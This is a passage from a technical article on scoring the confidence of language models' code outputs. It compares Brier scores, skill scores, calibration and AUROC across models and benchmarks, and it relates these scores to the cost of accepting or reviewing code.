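For CodeBERT on vulnerabilities, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of an entropy-based scorer from 0.129 to 0.022. AUARC stayed near 0.754, as expected when a correction hardly changes the ranking. This was above CodeBERT's accuracy of 0.633, so the scorer was informative both before and after recalibration.

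Defect prediction gave a more extreme result. One scorer, based on mutual information, had an ECE of 0.72 for CodeBERT, which isotonic regression lowered to 0.001. Yet the scorer's AUARC across the models was only 0.77 to 0.84, close to their ordinary accuracies of 0.76 to 0.85, while the best scorers reached 0.92 to 0.93. Despite its nearly perfect ECE, this scorer probably gave little or no help in choosing which classifications to trust.

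Isotonic regression can also make selection slightly worse by giving many programs the same confidence. If a team has time to review 50 programs and 200 share the lowest confidence, the recalibrated confidences don't show which 50 to choose. The team can avoid this by using the raw confidences to break ties.

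## Comparing scorers across models and benchmarks

A Brier score depends on the programs as well as the scorer, so two raw scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same programs and labels. Different models write different programs, and the base rate of correct programs usually differs too. Scores from different benchmarks also involve different problems, tests and sometimes programming languages.

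A May 2026 study by Bouchard and colleagues includes enough figures to show how much this matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrote one program per problem for 1,711 problems: 1,055 Python competition problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 basic Java exercises from MultiPL-E, and 270 database queries from LiveSQLBench. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer current. The researchers applied 12 scorers to the Python and Java programs and 11 to the queries, without recalibration. They report pass rates, AUROC, ECE and Brier scores, and we calculated the skill scores from these.

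### Scorers on the same programs

Two scorers that rate the same programs have the same uncertainty term. Dividing both Brier scores by it can't change their order, so the raw scores are enough to compare the scorers, with a paired bootstrap to check whether chance could explain the difference. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) similarly advises that the scaled Brier score, another name for the skill score, helps when base rates differ but adds little when methods are compared at a single base rate.

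These are results for eight ways of forecasting whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs were correct:

| Scorer | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.716 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.18 |
| Functional sets | 0.826 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.11 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.580 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.05 |
| Always the pass rate, 0.91 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.082 | 0 |
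| P(True) | 0.815 | 0.087 | 0.086 | −0.05 |
| Functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.152 | 0.104 | −0.27 |
| Equivalence rate | 0.826 | 0.200 | 0.151 | −0.84 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.767 | −8.4 |

Functional sets, a simpler version of functional entropy, counts the groups of programs that behave alike. It gives a confidence of 1 if all 11 programs form one group and 0 if no two behave alike.

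Functional entropy has the best AUROC of all 12 scorers, but its Brier score is worse than that of giving every program the pass rate as its confidence. Its confidences were too low for many correct programs, since only 9% of the programs were wrong and overconfidence alone could not produce an ECE of 0.152. This may be partly due to errors by the language model that judges whether two programs are equivalent. When Bouchard and colleagues ran a subset of the programs, they found that this judge had separated about 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs from others with identical outputs. Such errors make the model look less consistent than it is, which lowers the confidence.

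Stated confidence was much worse at ranking the programs but had the best Brier score, because its probabilities were closer to how often the programs were actually correct. It suits someone who needs a usable probability immediately. A team with labelled programs would probably do better to recalibrate one of the scorers that compare programs. The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so the small difference in Brier score between stated confidence and functional sets could be due to chance.

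*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) recommends comparing two systems by the plain difference between their scores. This difference is right on average in samples of any size, but a skill score, which uses the ratio of two noisy averages, is not. In an example with normally distributed errors, two equally good systems have an expected skill score relative to each other of 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2). This is −0.02 for 100 forecasts and −0.11 for 20, although the true value is 0. The Brier skill score was also biased in a simulation, so a significance test based on it would favour the reference system too often.

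### One scorer on different models

The plain difference in Brier scores no longer helps when the models have different base rates because, as Mason (2008) points out, forecasts of very common or very rare events easily get low scores. In an example from *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), a biased model for osteoporosis had a median Brier score of 0.064, while a perfect model for smoking had 0.168 because smoking was harder to predict.

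The same thing happens with functional sets on the Python problems:

| Model | Pass rate | Brier score of stating the pass rate | Brier score of functional sets | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.11 | 0.826 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.27 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.32 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0.35 | 0.855 |
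| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 0.34 | 0.856 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best raw Brier score and GPT-4o-mini has the worst, but the skill scores rank the models in almost exactly the reverse order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low Brier score comes mostly from its high pass rate. Functional sets improves on the Brier score from always predicting the pass rate by only 0.009 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o-mini.

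Researchers who study code models often report the skill score for this reason, as *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes. But the skill score also depends on the base rate. Take an invented scorer that flags 80% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones, whichever model wrote them. After perfect recalibration, it would have these results:

| Share of programs correct | Brier score of stating that share | Brier score of the scorer | Skill score | AUROC |
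|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 91% | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The scorer detects wrong programs equally well in each row. When few programs are wrong, however, most of the programs it flags are correct. At a base rate of 91%, a flagged program has a 72% chance of being correct, and at 99% it has a 96% chance. The flag therefore changes the forecast less, and the skill score falls.

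In Bouchard and colleagues' data, the AUROC of functional sets is only 0.03 lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for GPT-4o-mini, so the reversal doesn't show that the scorer is much worse at picking out Gemini's mistakes. The low skill score means that a user who already knows Gemini's pass rate gains little accuracy from the scorer's confidence. Wheatcroft makes a related objection to reading skill scores as a share of what is possible. A score of 1 would require knowing every outcome in advance, and nobody knows how close the best scorer could get with the evidence available.

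Even AUROC depends partly on which model wrote the code, because a strong model fails on different problems from a weak one and its mistakes may be subtler. To find out which of two models judges code better, researchers should have both rate the same programs. The raw Brier scores are then comparable again.

### How rounding affects the skill score

Bouchard and colleagues give pass rates to two decimal places. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published rate of 0.91 could have been rounded from anything between 0.905 and 0.915, so the uncertainty term is between 0.078 and 0.086. The skill score is then between 0.06 and 0.15 for functional sets, and between about 0 and 0.09 for the geometric mean of token probabilities. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the geometric mean does better than always predicting the pass rate.

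Rounding changes GPT-4o-mini's skill score by less than 0.001 because its pass rate is close to 0.5, where *p*(1 − *p*) is almost flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's pass rate on Java is 0.48 in the study's table and 0.49 in its text, but for the same reason this discrepancy makes almost no difference to its skill score.

Rounding the pass rate makes the skill score much less certain as models approach perfect results. With a published pass rate of 0.99, the uncertainty term could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so a Brier score of 0.008 could give a skill score between −0.61 and 0.46. Publishing the number of correct programs avoids this problem. For example, a pass rate of 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python could mean any number from 955 to 965 correct programs out of 1,055.

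### Results on different benchmarks

Comparing Brier scores across benchmarks can mislead in the same way. With functional entropy, GPT-4o-mini has a better skill score on Python (0.39) than on SQL (0.22), even though its Brier score is better on SQL (0.129, against 0.152 on Python). The Brier score on SQL is low partly because only 21% of the queries were correct, so always stating a confidence of 0.21 would score 0.166.

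The next table gives skill scores for functional sets and for whichever scorer had the lowest Brier score in each case:

| Model | Python: functional sets | Python: best scorer | Java: functional sets | Java: best scorer | SQL: functional sets | SQL: best scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
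| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.39 | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On Python, 28 of 60 combinations of model and scorer beat the pass rate, but only 7 of 60 did on Java and 12 of 55 on SQL. These counts are ours, and a few results were too close to zero to be sure. The columns for the best scorer are somewhat optimistic, because the best of 11 or 12 results is partly due to luck.

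On Java, no scorer reached a skill score of 0.1. Poor calibration explains part of this. Functional sets had an ECE between 0.23 and 0.31, and correcting the average gap in each bin lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE. With that correction, fitted on the same labels, the skill scores for functional sets would be at least 0.04 to 0.13 (our calculation), which is better than the raw results but still well below those on Python.

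Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's fixed boilerplate leaves less variety among the sampled programs. Incorrect labels may also contribute. All five models passed between 48% and 57% of the Java exercises, although their pass rates on the Python competition problems ranged from 51% to 91%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly all the competition problems but only about half of the basic exercises, which is odd. Unclear task descriptions or faulty tests would produce this pattern, and wrong labels would lower the resolution of every scorer.

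The main limitation of the SQL comparison is its small sample. Bouchard and colleagues advise caution about comparing scorers on 270 problems, and the Brier scores of functional entropy and functional sets differ by at most 0.013 on them.

### Why pooling benchmarks creates skill

It is tempting to combine the programs from several benchmarks and calculate a single skill score. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every program from an easy benchmark, where 90% are correct, and 0.2 to every program from an equally large hard one, where 20% are correct. It can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one within either benchmark, so its skill score is 0 in both. After pooling:

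- the scorer's Brier score is (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125,
- the base rate is 0.55, with an uncertainty term of 0.2475,
- the skill score is 1 − 0.125/0.2475 = 0.49.

The scorer's AUROC rises from 0.5 within each benchmark to 0.85 in the pooled data only because it identifies which benchmark each program came from. An AUROC of 0.85 is about as high as the best results in Bouchard and colleagues' study.

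Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe the same error in weather forecasting. They imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best possible forecast just reflects the island's climate. They simulated 40,000 days of forecasts and temperatures for each island, then pooled the data to score forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. As the islands' average temperatures moved apart, the pooled skill score and a skill score based on AUROC both rose, although the forecasts contained no information about any particular day. In real data on winter rain in the United States, a different measure of forecast skill was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but 0.28 when they averaged it over groups of locations with similar climates.

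Bouchard and colleagues keep their benchmarks separate; pooling them would have inflated the skill scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A forecast that stated only the model's pass rate on each of the three benchmarks would have a pooled skill score of 0.22. Functional sets would score 0.20, slightly worse than this uninformative forecast. Measured against each benchmark's own pass rate, the overall skill score of functional sets is about −0.02 (our calculation).

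A single benchmark can also pool different groups if it mixes languages, projects or levels of difficulty, as the results on effort ratings and on recalibration by language suggested. The resulting skill can still be useful to a team that handles a similar mixture. A study can show how much skill remains within the groups by also reporting the skill score relative to each group's own base rate.

### Averaging over benchmarks

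Hamill and Juras offer two ways to get a single number without the pooling error:

1. Average the Brier scores of the benchmarks, average their uncertainty terms, and calculate one skill score from the two averages.
2. Calculate a skill score for each benchmark, and average those.

Both methods weight their averages by the number of programs. Both give 0 to a scorer that always states each benchmark's base rate, but they can disagree about other scorers. Suppose a scorer has a skill score of 0.3 on a benchmark where half of the programs are correct. On another benchmark of the same size, where 98% are correct, it always states 0.9, which gives it a skill score of −0.33. The second method averages the two skill scores and gives −0.01. The first method gives 0.25, because 93% of the combined uncertainty comes from the benchmark with a base rate of 50%.

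The first method can therefore hide poor forecasts on a nearly solved benchmark, while the second lets a small error there cancel good forecasts elsewhere. Hamill and Juras warn that an average of skill scores may be sensitive to such outliers. For example, one of Bouchard and colleagues' scorers takes its confidence from the position where the model was least sure of the next token. Over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, its average skill score is −0.44 but its median is −0.06. Two results, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on Python, account for almost all of the difference.

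If every program in a group is correct, the uncertainty term is 0 and the skill score is undefined. Klassert follows a convention that sets it to 1 if the Brier score is also 0, and to minus infinity otherwise. A single group with a score of minus infinity would make the average across groups minus infinity too. This is a risk when researchers divide results by language or project and the model rarely fails.

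Other measures also become unstable when failures are rare. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the order in which the judge compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs for 100 Python problems. Over ten shuffles, the AUROC of functional sets ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.826 on the full benchmark. At a pass rate of 91%, a sample of 100 problems contains only about nine wrong programs.

Publishing each benchmark's skill score next to its base rate is best. If a single number is needed, the first method is more stable, but its result mainly reflects the benchmarks with base rates near 50%.

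### Where the reference rate should come from

The skill scores above use the base rate of the rated programs themselves, which slightly favours the reference forecast. Hamill and Juras prefer a rate from independent data or, if there is none, cross-validation, which keeps the rate separate from the forecasts being evaluated. For example, the reference forecast for each program can be the share correct among all the others. This multiplies the uncertainty term by *N*²/(*N* − 1)². For the running example's 100 programs, the term rises from 0.25 to 0.255 and the skill score from 0.06 to 0.08, but with 1,000 programs the choice makes little difference.

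Taking the reference rate from a different kind of task can change the skill score substantially. If a team used Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python pass rate of 0.91 as the reference for SQL, where the true rate was 0.45, the reference forecast would have a Brier score of 0.459, and the skill score of functional sets would rise from 0.16 to 0.55. The higher skill score would be fair only if the team would otherwise have assumed that 91% of the queries were correct.

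Some studies compare every model with the same fixed reference score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models on four-option multiple-choice questions, uses the score for random guessing at 25% confidence, which is 0.1875. This reference becomes easier to beat as models become more accurate. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

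The reference can affect comparisons even on the same task if researchers average skill scores over many small samples. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* found that, in simulations with very little data and a low base rate, a new method did better than two standard ones on the skill score but worse on the raw Brier score. The paper advises caution about this result because the base rate used for scaling came from a much larger test set.

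### Probes on two benchmarks

Klassert tested probes that estimate correctness from a model's hidden states on LiveCodeBench and on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical tasks that use more than 100 Python libraries. The table shows results for probes that read the last token of the code. We calculated the shares of correct solutions from the published label counts.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: share correct | LiveCodeBench: AUROC | LiveCodeBench: skill score | BigCodeBench: share correct | BigCodeBench: AUROC | BigCodeBench: skill score |
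|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 58% | 0.90 | 0.46 | 47% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.86 | 0.34 | 45% | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 44% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 57% | 0.85 | 0.33 | 38% | 0.73 | 0.08 |

On LiveCodeBench, the probe's skill scores for Nemotron and Qwen3-Coder are almost equal. Raw Brier scores, which we estimate would be about 0.06 for Nemotron and 0.13 for Qwen3-Coder, would make the probe look far better for Nemotron. Even the skill-score comparison is inexact, because Klassert excluded responses without code. These were about half of Nemotron's responses but only a tenth of Qwen3-Coder's, so the remaining programs cover different mixtures of problems.

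The gap between the benchmarks is much larger than the gaps between the models, and it does not seem to come mainly from how Klassert trained the probes. Probes trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82. For all four models, this was higher than the AUROC of the best probe trained and tested on BigCodeBench. Correctness is therefore easier to predict on LiveCodeBench, even for a probe that was not trained on it.

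One likely reason is that LiveCodeBench mixes easy and very hard problems. We estimate from Klassert's counts that Qwen3-Coder solved about 94% of its attempts at easy problems, 54% at medium ones and 13% at hard ones. A forecaster that used only the pass rate for each difficulty level would then get a skill score of at least 0.35 on the responses with code. The probe scored higher, at 0.46, but much of that score could come from recognising hard problems, just as the pooled forecasts for the two islands gained from differences in climate.

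Other scorers have also done poorly on BigCodeBench. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports skill scores of only about 0.01 to 0.02 for recalibrated token probabilities on this benchmark. The probes did better for three of the four models, but the two studies may differ in their models and prompts, and the prompt alone can change the result. When Klassert added worked examples to the BigCodeBench prompts, the skill score rose from −0.03 to 0.13 for GPT-OSS but fell from 0.10 to 0.03 for Qwen3-Coder. Each test set contained only about 228 problems, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

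Klassert also compared a probe with the multicalibration methods of Campos and colleagues on the programs from their study. The comparison is fair because the programs and labels were identical. The probe had a skill score of 0.59, against 0.47 for the best of their methods. The same kind of probe scored 0.48 on Klassert's own programs, which the same model wrote for the same benchmark. That score is not comparable with the 0.59, because only Campos and colleagues' data include responses without any code.

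### What to publish

Missing details often make it impossible to compare studies afterwards. A study that uses the Brier score should publish the following:

- **The programs.** Give the model version, benchmark version, prompt, sampling settings and number of programs per problem.
- **The labels.** Explain what counts as correct and describe any known faults in the tests.
- **The counts.** Give the numbers of correct and incorrect programs for each model and benchmark, rather than only a rounded pass rate.
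- **The exclusions.** Report how many responses had no code or no usable confidence, and how the study handled them. *ConfidenceBench*, for example, scores refusals instead of dropping them. For code, a comparison limited to problems where both models produced a program is a useful check.
- **The scorer.** Include the exact formula and any other models it uses. When Bouchard and colleagues replaced their equivalence judge with GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC of the equivalence rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro's SQL queries fell from 0.70 to 0.64.
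- **The Brier score.** Say whether the scale runs to 1 or 2, and give the score before and after recalibration. Describe the data used to fit the correction and confirm that no problem appears in both the fitting and test sets.
- **The reference.** Give the uncertainty term and skill score for each benchmark, and say where the reference rate came from.
- **The parts.** Report AUROC, the calibration term and resolution, with the method used to group the confidences.
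- **The uncertainty.** Give intervals that treat programs for the same problem as related, and paired intervals for differences between scorers.
- **The groups.** Show results by language and difficulty where there are enough failures, and explain the weights in any average.
- **A test of the calculation.** Hamill and Juras recommend checking that a forecast with no skill really scores 0. Researchers can do this by running each group's base rate through the same code as the scorer's confidences.
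- **The data.** Release a file with one row per program, containing the problem's identifier, its group, the raw and recalibrated confidences, and the label. Other researchers can then recalculate every measure and choose their own reference rate.

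## Relating the score to decisions about accepting or reviewing code

If a team uses a model's confidence to decide which programs to accept and which to review, the Brier score equals twice the team's average loss across all possible thresholds for accepting code.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose that reviewing a program costs $15 and always finds any fault, while accepting a faulty program without review costs $100 later. If a program has probability *q* of being correct, accepting it without review costs $100 × (1 − *q*) on average. This is less than $15 when *q* is above 0.85, so a team should accept programs with a confidence above 0.85 and review the rest.

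In general, the best threshold *c* is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an escaped fault. If reviews found only half of the faults, they would be worth less, and the threshold would fall to 0.70 (our calculation).

The team would still pay to review the faulty programs even with a perfect scorer, so it makes sense to count only avoidable costs. Accepting a wrong program costs $85 more than reviewing it, and reviewing a correct one wastes $15. As fractions of the $100, these costs are *c* and 1 − *c*. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

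The example scorer gives these costs, averaged over all 100 programs:

| Threshold *c* | Programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs reviewed | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.5*c* |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 80 | 33 | 3 | 0.03 + 0.3*c* |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 and above | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.5(1 − *c*) |

### Averaging over every threshold

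Take a correct program with confidence *p*. The team reviews it unnecessarily whenever *c* is at least *p*, at a cost of 1 − *c*. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this adds up to

∫ from *p* to 1 of (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)²/2.

The team accepts a wrong program whenever *c* is below *p*, at a cost of *c*, which adds up to

∫ from 0 to *p* of *c* d*c* = *p*²/2.

Each result is half the program's squared error, so doubling it and averaging over the programs gives the Brier score. In the example, the four rows of the table contribute 0.01, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.1175. Doubling that gives a Brier score of 0.235.

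Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved a much more general result, which covers all proper scoring rules. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains it using a weight *m*(*c*) that reflects how likely each threshold is and how much is at stake there. The score is then

- ∫ from *p* to 1 of (1 − *c*)*m*(*c*) d*c* for a correct program,
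- ∫ from 0 to *p* of *c* *m*(*c*) d*c* for a wrong one.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) gives log loss. Log loss therefore gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, while the Brier score weights them equally. (Some papers double the costs at the start instead of doubling the average. Flores and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of their main statement, but it appears in their proof.)

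The equal weighting amounts to assuming that an escaped fault costs every team that will use the scorer the same amount, and that the teams' review costs are spread evenly between zero and that amount. Teams for which a fault costs at least ten times as much as a review have thresholds of 0.9 or more, which cover only a tenth of the range.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) also shows that the average absolute error is the corresponding doubled cost for teams that choose their thresholds at random. In the example, the average absolute error is 0.384 and the Brier score is 0.235, so teams lower their doubled cost by 0.149 when they set the threshold to suit their costs.

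### Why one threshold can give a different answer

A team with a known threshold pays the cost at that threshold, which can be very different from the average. The next table compares four policies for the example programs:

| Threshold *c* | Use the scorer's confidence | Use the recalibrated confidence | Accept everything | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
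| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.65 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| 0.85 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the team accepts the 50 programs rated 0.9, of which 15 are wrong. This costs 0.15 per program, twice the 0.075 it would cost to review everything. In the dollar example, trusting the scorer would cost the team an extra $750 on the 100 programs, even though its skill score is positive, at 0.06.

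Recalibration prevents this loss by lowering 0.9 to 0.7, so the team reviews everything. But the recalibrated scorer still doesn't save the team any money. None of its groups reaches an 85% chance of being correct, so no code is worth accepting without review.

The same reasoning explains the calibration term. In the group rated 0.9, 70% of the programs are correct, so the overconfidence harms only teams with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, which accept programs they should review. A team with a threshold of 0.5 would accept these programs whether their confidence was 0.9 or 0.7, and a team with a threshold of 0.95 would review them in either case. For a harmed team with threshold *c*, the average loss per program is *c* − 0.7 higher than if it reviewed them. Integrating this from 0.7 to 0.9 and doubling the result gives 0.2² = 0.04, the squared gap between the confidence and the share correct.

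### The objection that the score does not measure usefulness

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that the Brier score can favour the wrong medical test. In its main example, 20% of patients have a dangerous condition that is easy to treat. One test detects 95% of cases but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. The other detects only half of cases but gives a false alarm for just 5% of healthy patients. The Brier score favours the second test, but doctors should prefer the first because a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary treatment.

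The example carries over directly to code if "ill" means faulty and "treat" means review. For 100 programs, 20 of them faulty, and an escaped fault that costs 20 times as much as a review, the results are as follows (costs are our calculation):

| Policy | Faulty programs missed | Correct programs reviewed | Brier score | Cost per program at *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 1 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.030 |
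| Specific test | 10 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.097 |
| Review everything | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Accept everything | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.190 |

The specific test has the best Brier score, but using it leads to more than twice the loss of reviewing everything. These scores treat a test result as a confidence of 0 or 1, which is a poor forecast. But the specific test still scores better than the other test when calibrated probabilities replace the results, with 0.117 against 0.139.

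Assel and colleagues found a similar problem with two miscalibrated models of illness risk. The one that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but was more useful to doctors who wanted to avoid missing cases. Similarly, a team with a high confidence threshold for accepting code may be better off with an underconfident scorer than with an overconfident one that has a better Brier score.

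They recommend *net benefit* instead. For code, this would be

share of programs that are faulty and reviewed − share that are correct and reviewed × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

Flores and colleagues show that this is a rescaled version of the cost. In the notation used here, it equals the share of faulty programs minus the cost divided by *c*, so the two measures rank scorers the same way at any given threshold.

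Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether a test should go into clinical use. They say that they are not arguing against the score in general and that they use it themselves in the early stages of building models.

### Reporting costs at the relevant thresholds

The most direct reply is to report the loss at the confidence thresholds that matter. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for language models that call software tools. A correct call earned 1 point and no call earned 0. A wrong call lost 1/9, 1 or 9 points, depending on how dangerous mistakes were, so the best confidence thresholds for making a call were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

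Recalibrating the token probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave a calibration error of 0.027 on a smoothed version of ECE. But using the recalibrated confidence to decide when to call a tool yielded 0 points at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the same as never calling one. A scorer that also compared the outputs of the model's intermediate layers had a higher calibration error, 0.041, but yielded 0.071 points per request at the 0.5 threshold.

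Accuracy also depends on the cost at a single threshold, *c* = 0.5, where accepting a wrong program and reviewing a correct one are equally bad. It equals 1 minus twice that cost, which for the example scorer is 1 − 0.36 = 64%. The two mistakes are rarely equally bad for code that a team plans to release. Flores and colleagues had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

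### Averaging over a narrower range

A team may know roughly what its threshold is without knowing it exactly. Flores and colleagues derive a version of the Brier score for thresholds between two limits, *a* and *b*:

1. Raise any confidence below *a* to *a*, and lower any above *b* to *b*.
2. Calculate the Brier score of these adjusted confidences.
3. Adjust the labels in the same way, so that 0 becomes *a* and 1 becomes *b*, and calculate their Brier score against the original labels.
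4. Subtract the second score from the first and divide by 2(*b* − *a*) to get the average cost.

For the example scorer and thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95, the two scores are 0.355 and 0.32125, so the average loss is (0.355 − 0.32125)/0.3 = 0.1125. Reviewing everything would give an average loss of 0.0625. A team with a threshold in this range therefore has good reason not to use the scorer without recalibrating it.

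The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.3, stating 0.6 gives the same score as stating 0.3, because a team with a threshold of at least 0.80 would review the program either way.

When Flores and colleagues applied their score to the medical example, with limits that correspond to 0.80 and 0.95 here, the sensitive test scored better, with 0.12 against 0.18 (both twice the average loss). Their rerun of the prediction models is less convincing, because the model labelled well calibrated scored slightly worse than a version that underestimated risk. That should not happen with a proper score and a million simulated patients.

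They also tested the method on real breast cancer data, where guidelines disagree on whether to offer preventive treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned for decisions near 2% had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of three other models. But its average decision loss for risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than theirs (our calculation).

*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) keeps the whole range of thresholds but gives more weight to those that experts consider likely. Flores and colleagues object that experts can usually name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, but would find it hard to say how quickly the weight should decrease away from the most likely one.

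### Keeping the Brier score when costs are unknown

The remaining reply is that the Brier score measures the quality of a model's probabilities, which is also worth knowing. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* distinguishes this quality from the probabilities' usefulness in a clinic, and treats the analysis of consequences as a second step. Levinstein similarly uses scoring rules to value a probability before anyone knows which decision it will inform.

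Researchers who publish a scorer for code usually can't choose one threshold that suits all their readers, who may be writing throwaway scripts or payment systems. The Brier score is a reasonable summary here, although its equal weighting of thresholds is a convention rather than a finding about what software teams need. A plot of the expected loss at every threshold, which *Threshold Choice Methods* calls a Brier curve, would serve all these readers and requires no additional data.

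### When the number of reviews is fixed

A threshold assumes that the team can review as many programs as fall below it. If the team has time for exactly *K* reviews, it should review the *K* programs with the lowest confidence. Suppose that *F* programs are faulty and the reviews find *T* of them. The total cost is

*c*(*F* − *T*) + (1 − *c*)(*K* − *T*) = *cF* + (1 − *c*)*K* − *T*.

Only *T* depends on the scorer. Flores and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, the best scorer is the one that finds the most faults, whatever the costs. Only the order of the confidences then matters, not their values.

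An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows this for every budget. Evaluators sort the programs by confidence, remove the lowest ones step by step, and plot the share correct among those that remain. The example scorer gives these points, with ties broken at random:

| Programs reviewed | Faults found | Share correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 17 | 59% |
| 35 | 26 | 63% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% |

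If the team chose 20 programs at random, it would find about 10 faulty ones, and about half of the rest would still be correct. Beyond 50 reviews, the curve stays at 70% because the scorer doesn't distinguish between the programs rated 0.9.

The average height of the curve is the AUARC used in the study of code classifiers. It is 0.65 for the example scorer, compared with 0.50 for random order and 0.85 for perfect order (our calculation). Half of this average comes from removing more than 50 programs, which is irrelevant to a team that can review only 20. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that the curves can become unstable at high rejection rates, where a few ranking errors greatly affect the small set that remains. A team that knows how many programs it can review should therefore compare scorers at that number.

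The curve can't show whether a review is worth its cost, so a team needs calibrated confidence to decide when to stop reviewing. With a threshold of 0.3, only the 20 programs rated 0.2 are worth reviewing, and a team that used its full budget of 50 reviews would waste money on the other 30.

### Confidence for individual lines and tokens

Reviewers also have to decide where to look within a program. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, December 2025) tested whether scorers could predict which parts of a program need editing. The study used two older models, GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, on 1,775 problems from four benchmarks. Three contain short, self-contained problems, and the fourth, RepoCod, comes from popular GitHub projects.

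Passing or failing the tests labels only the whole program, so they created labels for its parts as follows:

1. Each model wrote one program per problem, and tests checked it.
2. If the program failed, two stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. They could see the failing tests and, where there was one, a correct solution.
3. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed all the tests. If there was none, they compared the program with the correct solution instead.
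4. Tokens that the repair left alone got the label 1, and those it changed got 0. A line got 1 only if all its tokens did.

These labels are approximate, because there may be a smaller repair or an equally good one elsewhere in the program. The method also excludes many of the hardest cases. On LiveCodeBench, which has no correct solutions to use instead, the researchers had to discard 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failed programs (our calculation).

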